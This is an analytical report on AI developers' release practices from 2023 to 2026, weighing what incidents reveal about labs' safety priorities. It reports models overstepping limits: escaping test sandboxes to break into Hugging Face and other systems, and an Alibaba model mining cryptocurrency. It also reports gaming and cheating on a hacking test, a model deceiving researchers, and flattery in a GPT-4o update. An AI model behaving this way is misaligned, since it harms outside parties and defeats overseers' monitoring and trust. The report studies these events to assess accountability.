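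Lack of candour with regulators is the warning sign people most often draw from Cruise's story, but it could not have predicted the accident because the omissions came the day after. They might have predicted how Cruise would handle its next accident, but the DMV took its driverless cars off the road before there could be one. Candour also affects the outcome directly, because misrepresentation was one of the DMV's legal grounds for the suspension. A company that hides an accident is therefore more likely to lose its permit, even if its cars are no more dangerous than anyone else's.

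Candour also does not clearly separate the companies before their failures. Uber defied the DMV openly, and it gave its misleading account of the red light to the press. Candour still matters because regulators rely on companies for most of what they know about a crash. A company that leaves things out makes its whole safety record less trustworthy, including the good parts. Cruise's five million miles without a pedestrian injury looked less reassuring after it filed a false report about the first such injury.

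Tesla is a better test because the warning sign came first. NHTSA questioned its late crash reports in August 2025, a year before the Cybercab carried a paying passenger. If candour about crashes predicts safety, Tesla's driverless cars should have more serious crashes per mile than Waymo's did at a similar stage. Checking this will require tens of millions of miles of driving and timely crash reports.

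## Rushed AI releases and what followed

AI developers have now been racing for almost four years. That is long enough to check whether their conduct in 2023 and 2024 predicted their conduct in 2025 and 2026, as was done for the self-driving companies.

News reports tend to mix different kinds of failure. In a *release failure*, a developer releases a product before finishing its checks, or without the safety documents it promised. In a *set-up failure*, someone sets up a test incorrectly, for example by leaving open an internet connection that should be closed. In a *behaviour failure*, the model does something its developer did not want. One event can involve all three, but only a release failure is direct evidence of a rushed deployment.

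### The early record, 2023 and 2024

Ten days after launching Bing's chatbot in February 2023, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each, because the chatbot's threats to users tended to come in long ones. Clearer evidence that Microsoft had skipped a safety step emerged in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The New York Times that the company had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before getting the required approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this and then confirmed it.

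Google announced its chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft unveiled the new Bing. An advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bloomberg later reported, from internal documents and unnamed employees, that staff had begged Google not to launch Bard and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that found it was not ready. The manager said she had told senior executives about the risks, and that they chose a limited release. In 2024 Google had to suspend an image generator that drew historically inaccurate pictures of people, and it cut back its AI search answers after some recommended putting glue on pizza.

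OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. According to unnamed people, it gave its safety team less than a week for the final tests and sent out invitations to the launch party before that testing began. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but that nobody had cut corners, as Windows Central reported in *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. OpenAI's safety document for the model suggests a longer process. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen points out that outside testers had been trying early versions since the beginning of March. Both accounts could be accurate, because an early version may differ a good deal from the released one.

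In August 2024 xAI released an image generator with so few limits that users immediately made fake pictures of politicians committing crimes. Anthropic, by contrast, had a chatbot ready in 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the race. Meta is hard to classify because it let anyone download its models, which carries risks that have little to do with haste.

At the end of 2024, an observer would probably have expected less trouble from Anthropic than from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI. Microsoft had already shown some sign of learning. In June 2024 it postponed Recall, a feature that regularly takes screenshots, after security researchers found that other people could easily read them. It released a more secure version ten months later.

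### Failures after release

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because it made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI said the update had done well in its standard tests and with trial users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The episode is evidence of how OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts against popularity with users, but it doesn't quite fit the definition of a rushed deployment, since OpenAI seems to have finished the checks it had planned.

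In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him and that the company had squeezed months of safety testing into a week to beat Google. OpenAI denied responsibility. Even if the chatbot contributed to his death, it isn't clear that the short final tests did. They were meant to detect catastrophic risks, such as help with making weapons, and probably would not have revealed how the model would respond to a troubled teenager over several months.

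Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety document about three weeks later, although it had promised the US government in 2023 that it would report on important new models. Google said it had tested the model before release. If so, only the disclosure was late, but outsiders could not check. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety document, arguing that the model was not advanced enough to need one.

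xAI has the most repetitive record. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and promised stricter reviews of such changes. Less than two months later, another change to its instructions preceded the "MechaHitler" episode. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the following day and did not publish a safety document for it until August. Around the New Year of 2026, users of X, Musk's social network, had Grok make sexualised pictures of real women and some children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and xAI tightened the limits after about two weeks.

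The first two episodes have a similar cause, which suggests that the promised reviews had not worked. The third resembles the loosely restricted image generator of 2024, making it the best example among AI developers of an early warning that predicted the type of later failure as well as the fact that one would occur. But xAI may have left the limits loose on purpose, since Musk had advertised Grok as less restricted than its rivals. A deliberate policy like that could persist even if the company never rushed.

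### How long OpenAI tested its models

Complaints about short tests returned with o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the Financial Times anonymously that they now had "just days" for work that used to take months. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, one of them said testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also said publicly that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time.

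OpenAI replied that it needed less time for testing because it had automated some of its tests. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025).

An invented example shows how much the automation would have had to achieve. The people who spoke to the Financial Times said that testers had needed two months to discover some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities. Suppose that this is the average time for finding a hidden ability, and that the chance of finding it is the same every day. The chance of finding it within d days is then

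1 − e^(−d/60)

This is about 95 percent for six months of testing and 11 percent for a week. To reach 95 percent in a week, testers would need to work about 26 times as fast. Automation might manage that for tests that use standard questions, but this seems less likely for problems nobody has thought to ask about, which are the ones that take people months to discover.

Testing times did not simply keep shrinking, though:

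| Model | Released | Reported time for testing | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Up to six months for outside testers | Unnamed testers |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Less than a week for final safety tests | Unnamed people |
| o3 | April 2025 | Days for some testers | Eight unnamed people |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Four weeks of access for METR | METR |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Weeks of testing by the US government | The Next Web |

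The rows describe different testers doing different work, so they can't be compared exactly, and four weeks of access doesn't mean four weeks of testing. But METR's four weeks of access in August 2025 is evidence that OpenAI didn't permanently cut every tester's access to a few days.

GPT-5.6 received unusually heavy outside scrutiny. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to restrict the launch, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the first request of its kind. OpenAI complied but said it did not want this to become the norm. The Information, citing one unnamed person, reported that chief executive Sam Altman had told staff the restricted launch was the best way to a wide release as soon as possible. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, reports that about 20 partners had early access. Altman said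 in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) that OpenAI made "many changes" after talks with the administration. In the model's safety document, OpenAI described the testing of its safeguards as more intensive than for any earlier release.

That summer, other testers were still complaining that they got days instead of weeks for testing, according to the Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, which names neither the testers nor the developers they meant. The article also suggests why such complaints are usually anonymous. Developers give outsiders access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said testers therefore have to stay on their good side.

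### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, played a smaller part. Forlini (2026) reports that the models also reached four other outside services.

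This was partly a behaviour failure, because the models were trying to cheat. They searched other people's systems for answers to the test problems. Some reasoned that this was probably unauthorised but carried on, and others declined to take part. The test's 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the problems that the models discussed with one another.

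The test setup was also at fault. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet, but the models found and used flaws in it. For the test, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have, to find out what the models could do without them. In a later experiment, adding the public version's instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

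That argument does not explain why OpenAI ran the test without its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning. Monitoring shouldn't make a model worse at hacking, so leaving it out did not make the test more accurate. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

The company also failed to act on what it did notice:

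| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw a model using the internet without permission and leaving messages for others |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, but staff on call decided not to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI began repairing the damaged system, and then resumed testing |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its models to the attack on Hugging Face |
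| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the alert of 27 June. OpenAI stopped the tests almost eight weeks after the first warning sign, and disclosed the attack one day after learning the cause. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in by then, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret for long.

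Two OpenAI employees had warned about the missing safeguard months earlier. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes emails in which they told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time. This is the AI record's closest example of a documented shortcut followed by the failure it risked. The employees are unnamed, but the newspaper saw the emails. Only the employees' word supports their further claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

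The emails do not show that OpenAI shortened the evaluation of GPT-5.6 in particular. The Times did not say which models the emails concerned, and the government's involvement had delayed GPT-5.6's release. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, an OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes every safety concern seriously but recognises that it needs to improve faster.

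Outside testing did not reveal the problem either. On 26 June, the day before staff dismissed the alert, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. It was somewhat reassured by OpenAI's openness about such behaviour and listed the company's "extensive monitoring" of models used internally as a good sign. That monitoring did not cover the tests in which the models were already getting onto the internet. METR did warn that nobody could verify this kind of safeguard without deep access to a developer's internal systems, and it disclosed that OpenAI had had the right to review its text.

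The attack had little to do with a rushed release. The main model behind it had not been released, and the launch of GPT-5.6, the part of OpenAI's work that outsiders could examine, looked more careful than usual. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argued after the attack that release is no longer the important barrier, because a misbehaving model can do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, judging AI developers by their launches will increasingly miss the stages of development where haste matters most.

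### Break-ins at other developers

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a human configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model put harmful code in a public software repository. Anthropic nonetheless judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

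OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, while Anthropic's had access by mistake. The behaviour of OpenAI's models is therefore more alarming, but Anthropic's error was more basic, since checking whether a test is connected to the internet requires no understanding of AI.

Meta's case came from a similar error, but an outside testing company made it, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported that there were three such companies in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

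There had been earlier warnings. *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) reports that in March developers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba found one of their models trying to mine cryptocurrency after making an unauthorised connection. In April Anthropic's head of model safety, Sam Bowman, received an email from a model under test telling him it was on the internet. The Decoder reported that METR had also documented dozens of cases of models acting against their developers' intentions at all the major AI companies.

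The disclosures clustered in time, much like car recalls. Anthropic's first came nine days after OpenAI's, Meta's in early August, and Google's in September. Developers may have found it easier to admit to a break-in after OpenAI had received the worst of the publicity. They may also have searched their own records only after learning what to look for, in which case the cluster reflects better detection.

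### Pauses and a cancelled model

OpenAI became more cautious after the attack. On 7 August it announced that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety rules. It also said it was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. New monitoring was using about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitored.

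OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the critical level, the first to do so. OpenAI gave it to a small group of organisations first. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release was already some weeks late, partly because of the pause and partly because the company had spent extra time on safety. At the end of the month OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests GPT-6.1 Astra had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

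These decisions are evidence against the persistence hypothesis, because a company that always put its launch dates first would have released GPT-6.1. They are better evidence than a promise would be, because OpenAI lost time and money by making them in the middle of a race.

They do not prove lasting change. The pause on Astra was partial, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own rules required it to slow down until it had the right safeguards. State attorneys general were also asking questions about the attack, and one had sent a subpoena. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Heidecke, who had defended the short tests of o3, had already left. OpenAI still launched three new models in September. The drug companies that became more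 cautious after a serious error tended to relax again over several years, so a few months of caution can't show whether the change will last.

Anthropic took the opposite position that August, maintaining that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a reversal of the two companies' usual roles. Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if its models became too dangerous, but it weakened that commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Anthropic may have been right that its safeguards were good enough. But anyone forecasting from their reputations in 2024 would have expected Anthropic, rather than OpenAI, to pause.

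So far, the only evidence that Microsoft has changed is on paper. The safety board that should have approved its Bing test in India also existed on paper. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task if they could finish it only by getting around the rules. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned to have a revised version guide its work from 2027.

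### Comparing the developers

| Developer | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Squeezed tests of GPT-4o (unnamed sources) | Short tests of o3 (mostly unnamed sources); flattering update withdrawn; attack on Hugging Face; Astra delayed and GPT-6.1 cancelled |
| Google | Faulty launches of Bard, an image generator and AI search answers | Late safety document; break-ins during tests |
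| Microsoft | Bing tested without approval; Recall postponed | Draft code on human control |
| xAI | Image generator with few limits | Two failures of Grok's instructions; sexualised images |
| Anthropic | First chatbot held back | Four break-ins during tests; declined to pause |
| Meta | Little evidence of haste | Break-in after a contractor's error |

Having had a break-in is almost no evidence of which developers are careless, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had at least one. If an observer had sorted those four into careful and careless in 2024, every developer in both groups would later have had a break-in, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. Microsoft and xAI did not confirm one, but they may have run fewer tests of this kind or examined the results less closely, so it does not follow that they were the most careful of the six.

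Counting incidents doesn't help much in comparing companies. In the Times report, OpenAI had the most incidents that caused concern, with more than ten. But when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its hacking tests, most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither count adjusts for how much testing each model had. In some counts, caution even adds to a company's total. An automated monitor run by the OECD logged the pause on Astra as an incident or hazard in *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026).

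The type of failure is more useful for deciding what to fix. Anthropic and Meta needed better checks on how people set up tests, OpenAI needed monitoring and clearer rules about who could stop a test, and xAI needed to control changes to its chatbot's instructions. All four developers with break-ins also had models that went further than they should have once online. A fault shared by rival companies probably comes from the way the whole industry trains its models, so it is weak evidence about any one company's attitude to safety.

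Repeated failures distinguish them better. xAI announced a repair and had a similar failure within two months, which is hard to attribute to bad luck. OpenAI faced reports of rushed or poorly monitored tests in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and its head of safety changed during that period. The number of reports may partly reflect how closely journalists follow OpenAI compared with most of its rivals, and how many former employees are willing to talk about it. Staff complaints are also no longer limited to OpenAI. In November 2026 researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic accused their managers of putting the race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Anthropic's four cases are hard to count because they may amount to one configuration mistake found four times.

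Developers differed most in how they responded. OpenAI was slow to recognise the attack, but it then delayed valuable products and let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate. However, Redwood Research wrote that OpenAI had removed important information from their account and that the two sides could not agree on how to describe it. xAI restored an earlier version of Grok within hours in July 2025, but another scandal still followed. A developer's response to one failure may help predict how it will handle the next, but this has not yet been tested because most of these responses are only a few months old.

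Outsiders have good evidence that OpenAI's checks were incomplete, but weaker evidence that the race was to blame. OpenAI has admitted that it left the monitoring out of the July tests and that its staff had missed early signs, and METR made its remark about o3 on the record. The claim that launch dates caused the thin testing comes almost entirely from anonymous sources and from emails that only the Times has seen.

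## What outsiders can infer about an AI lab's priorities

A lab's *priority* on safety is how much it will give up for safety when safety conflicts with another goal, such as an early launch, revenue or a more capable model. Suppose a month's delay would cut the chance of serious harm from 2 percent to 1 percent. A lab that accepts the delay gives safety a higher priority than one that launches on time. Both may employ many safety researchers and publish long safety documents, so outsiders may see no difference between them until such a conflict arises.

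The priority a lab gives to safety is different from its competence, luck and candour. Competence is how much the lab's efforts improve safety. A lab could postpone a launch for two months and spend the time on the wrong tests. A lab that skips a check may be lucky that there was nothing to find. Candour is how much the lab tells outsiders, and a lab could test its models thoroughly and still hide embarrassing results.

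Anthropic's break-ins in 2026 began with a configuration error, which is evidence about its competence at setting up tests. OpenAI's executives reportedly answered a warning about monitoring by saying that tests had to go as fast as possible. They were choosing between speed and monitoring, both of which they wanted, so their answer is evidence about the lab's priorities. It also partly reflects the race, because a lab with a rival close behind loses more from each week of delay.

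### Five explanations for an incident

An incident at an AI lab has at least five possible explanations:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The lab gives safety a low priority | Managers skipped a check or overruled a warning to save time |
| The technology is hard to control | Rivals that finished their checks had the same failure |
| People use the product heavily | The number of incidents per user or per test is ordinary |
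| The lab detects more of its incidents | Its own staff found the incident, perhaps in old records |
| The lab discloses more of what it detects | It announced the incident before anyone else knew |

Low priority and hard technology both raise the defect rate in the formula for recall counts, and the other three explanations each match one of the formula's other factors. Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, models from four developers broke into real systems during tests, which points to hard technology, but OpenAI had also left out its usual monitoring.

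### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much each kind of observation should change an outsider's mind. In this example, where all the figures are invented, a careless lab gives safety a low priority and a careful lab gives it a high one. The outsider starts with even odds between the two.

Suppose a careless lab has an incident in 90 percent of years, and even a careful lab has one in 60 percent because the technology is hard for everyone. The likelihood ratio of an incident is then 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. If an outsider starts with even odds that a lab is careless, a year with an incident changes the odds to 1.5 to 1, which raises the probability from 50 to 60 percent.

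Outsiders often learn of an incident only if the lab discloses it, though. If the careless lab discloses 40 percent of its incidents and the careful one discloses 90 percent, the chance of a disclosed incident in a given year is

careless: 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36

careful: 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54

The likelihood ratio is now 0.36 / 0.54, or about 0.67, so the probability of carelessness falls to 40 percent. The incident suggests that the lab is careless, but its willingness to announce the incident is stronger evidence that it is careful.

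Suppose 40 percent of careless labs release a model before finishing the tests their own rules require, and only 5 percent of careful labs do. The likelihood ratio is 8, so seeing such a release raises the probability that a lab is careless from 50 percent to 89 percent.

| What outsiders learn | Chance if careless | Chance if careful | Probability of carelessness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab had an incident this year | 90% | 60% | 60% |
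| The lab disclosed an incident this year | 36% | 54% | 40% |
| The lab disclosed no incident this year | 64% | 46% | 58% |
| The lab released a model before finishing its own tests | 40% | 5% | 89% |

With these figures, a year of silence should worry an outsider slightly more than a disclosed incident.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If a fierce race led 20 percent of careful labs to release early, the likelihood ratio would fall from 8 to 2 and the final probability from 89 to 67 percent. If the ratio stayed at 8 but only one lab in ten was initially assumed to be careless, the final probability would be 47 percent instead of 89. The figure for disclosed incidents could even move in the opposite direction if careful and careless labs were about equally candid, or if victims and journalists exposed most incidents anyway. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, for example,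 is weaker evidence of its candour than an unprompted admission would have been.

### When several incidents count as one

If a lab had an incident in each of three years, and the causes were unrelated, an outsider could multiply the likelihood ratios. Three ratios of 1.5 give about 3.4, which raises the probability of carelessness from 50 to 77 percent. But if one mistake caused all three incidents, multiplying the ratios would count that mistake three times.

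The general rule for two incidents, A and B, is

P(A and B | careless) = P(A | careless) × P(B | careless and A)

The same rule holds for a careful lab. When B follows from the mistake that caused A, the last factor is close to 1 for both kinds of lab, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio and the probability stays at 60 percent. Anthropic's four break-ins may be an example.

A single launch date set too early can produce several signs of trouble, such as short tests, a late safety document and complaints from staff. Together, these signs are stronger evidence that the lab rushed that launch than any one of them would be, but they don't amount to three separate decisions to rush.

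Once a lab has announced that it fixed a failure, it knows the cause, and a careful lab should be much less likely to let the failure recur.

### Ranking the evidence

The most useful evidence is a choice that the lab controlled, that a careful lab would seldom make and that has few innocent explanations. Nobody has measured likelihood ratios for AI labs, so any ranking is a matter of judgement. From most to least informative, a reasonable one is:

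1. breaking a written commitment
2. repeating a failure with a known cause
3. concealing an incident
4. accepting a costly delay for the sake of safety
5. responding well or badly after an incident

Among the signs outsiders can use, a broken written commitment ranks first because the lab has already said what it thinks safety requires. Outsiders can check whether the lab did what it promised without having to decide how much testing is enough. This works only if the commitment is precise, and it can be unfair to labs that promise a lot, since a lab with no written rules can't be faulted this way. Openly weakening a commitment is less damning than quietly breaking it, because the lab may have found the old rule unworkable. But a lab can also avoid breaking its rules by loosening them whenever they become inconvenient.

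Repeated failures rank second as evidence of a lab's priorities because the lab already knew about the problem. xAI's chatbot failed in a similar way less than two months after the company promised stricter reviews. Repeated failures could still reflect incompetence, since a lab can try hard to fix a fault and fail.

Concealment would rank higher as evidence if the invented figures were right. The careless lab hides incidents in 54 percent of years (0.90 × 0.60) and the careful lab in 6 percent (0.60 × 0.10). If outsiders are equally likely to discover either lab's hidden incidents, discovering one raises the probability that the lab is careless to 90 percent. But that figure depends on the assumption that careless labs are much more secretive. Cruise's incomplete report on its 2023 accident was evidence about its candour, but weaker evidence of how well it had tested its cars. Concealment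 also gives outsiders reason to doubt everything else a lab has reported, including its good results.

A costly delay or cancellation, such as OpenAI's delay of one model and cancellation of another in 2026, is evidence that a lab gives safety high priority. But outsiders can seldom tell how much a delay cost or whether the product was otherwise ready, and pressure from regulators can make even a careless lab wait. A voluntary delay with a clear cost would rank higher as evidence.

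Responses after an incident rank last because publicity, lawsuits and customers push careful and careless labs towards the same apologies and repairs. They become more informative with time, as outsiders learn whether the repair worked and whether the lab still follows its new rules after attention fades. The number of incidents alone is weaker evidence than any of the five.

### Do companies keep their promises?

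In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

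Companies met 53 percent of the indicators on average. OpenAI met the most, 25 of 30, and Apple met four. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17 percent on that commitment, and 11 scored zero.

A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments. Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and most of the commitments didn't require them to publish anything. A company might also have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. Other scores were too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, many of them because they didn't make models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents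 the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study is even weaker evidence of companies' priorities, because many of the promises were easy to keep. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. One of the more relevant indicators was whether a company gave its trust and safety team enough resources or authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection met it, while OpenAI, which had the highest total score, did not.

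The rule against using leaks and press reports made the scoring fairer, because every company could raise its score by publishing more. It also excluded much of the evidence at the top of the ranking. Microsoft came fourth with 73 percent, a score that could not reflect news of its unapproved Bing test in India.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. Its latest *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, written safety rules, governance, and the harm the companies' products have already done.

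The institute's staff gathered public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the areas.

Anthropic came first with a C+. Six of the nine companies in the index scored a D+ or lower, and no company scored above a D+ on plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The grades can be set beside the scores from Wang and colleagues:

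| Company | White House indicators met by end of 2024 | Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | F |

The two rankings are similar, but they only partly confirm each other because both depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. It also could not check most of the companies' claims, and it warns that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the survey, so not responding may explain some of its fall. But the reviewers also had considerable evidence against it, including the sexualised images that Grok had produced.

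Some indicators, such as whether a company answered the institute's own survey, have little to do with how carefully it tests its models. Another such indicator is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be made safe, which a careful company could reasonably decline to do. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

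The Future of Life Institute (2026) also wants the index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". If that works, companies will improve whatever the index measures. Publishing a whistleblowing policy is easier than postponing a launch, so grades may rise faster than safety does.

A small test of the index came within weeks of its publication. The reviewers had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its broad range of tests, but in July its models escaped from a test that the company was not properly monitoring. One of the index's detailed findings was a better warning than the grade. OpenAI had disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of "broad internal use", and the index recommended assessing the risks of internal use before it began. Anthropic also had break-ins despite its first place, but similar ones had happened or were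 about to happen at several other developers, so they are weak evidence about the ranking.

The index's findings on pauses are more direct evidence of the labs' priorities. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to stop on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some of the revised promises depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them.

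Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also said that they would support a pause, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. This promise commits a lab to nothing until the others agree, so outsiders can infer very little from it about the lab's priorities. The race models also predict this position for a careful lab, because a lab that stops alone may lose its place to a rival.

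Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This is good evidence that the company will give up money to keep some limits on how its model is used, but weaker evidence that it would delay a launch to do more testing.

Outsiders can also learn about labs' choices from staff warnings, but speaking up is safer at some labs than at others. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and the reviewers said that Meta actively enforced an agreement that stops people from criticising it. A lab with few public complaints may therefore have fewer problems, or its employees may be more afraid to report them, as in the hospital units where staff hid drug errors.

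### What the disclosure laws will reveal

Three American states have passed laws that make some of these voluntary disclosures compulsory. The strictest requirements apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety rules, follow them, and explain any important change within 30 days (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model. Publishing a safety document three weeks after the model, as Google did in 2025, would now probably break the law.

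Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, mostly covering deaths, injuries and harm from catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It isn't clear that the break-in at Hugging Face would qualify, since nobody was hurt and it happened during a test.

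The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The period starts when the developer determines, or has enough information to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred. This leaves less room than the recall rules do for delaying a report by putting off the decision. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a developer breaks its own safety rules. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2 percent of that revenue, which may be less than the company would lose by launching late. In November, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

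Outsiders won't be able to read the incident reports in California or New York, because both states' laws exempt them from public-records requests. Each state will give its legislature and governor a yearly summary, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. The summaries must be anonymous and combine all the companies' incidents. CalMatters (2025) reports that even the copies California shares with lawmakers may leave out what companies describe as trade secrets.

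These summaries should help establish a base rate, which AI has lacked. They won't help much in comparing labs, because they won't name the labs. The laws also don't require the summaries to record how much people used each model, so a rising total will be hard to interpret.

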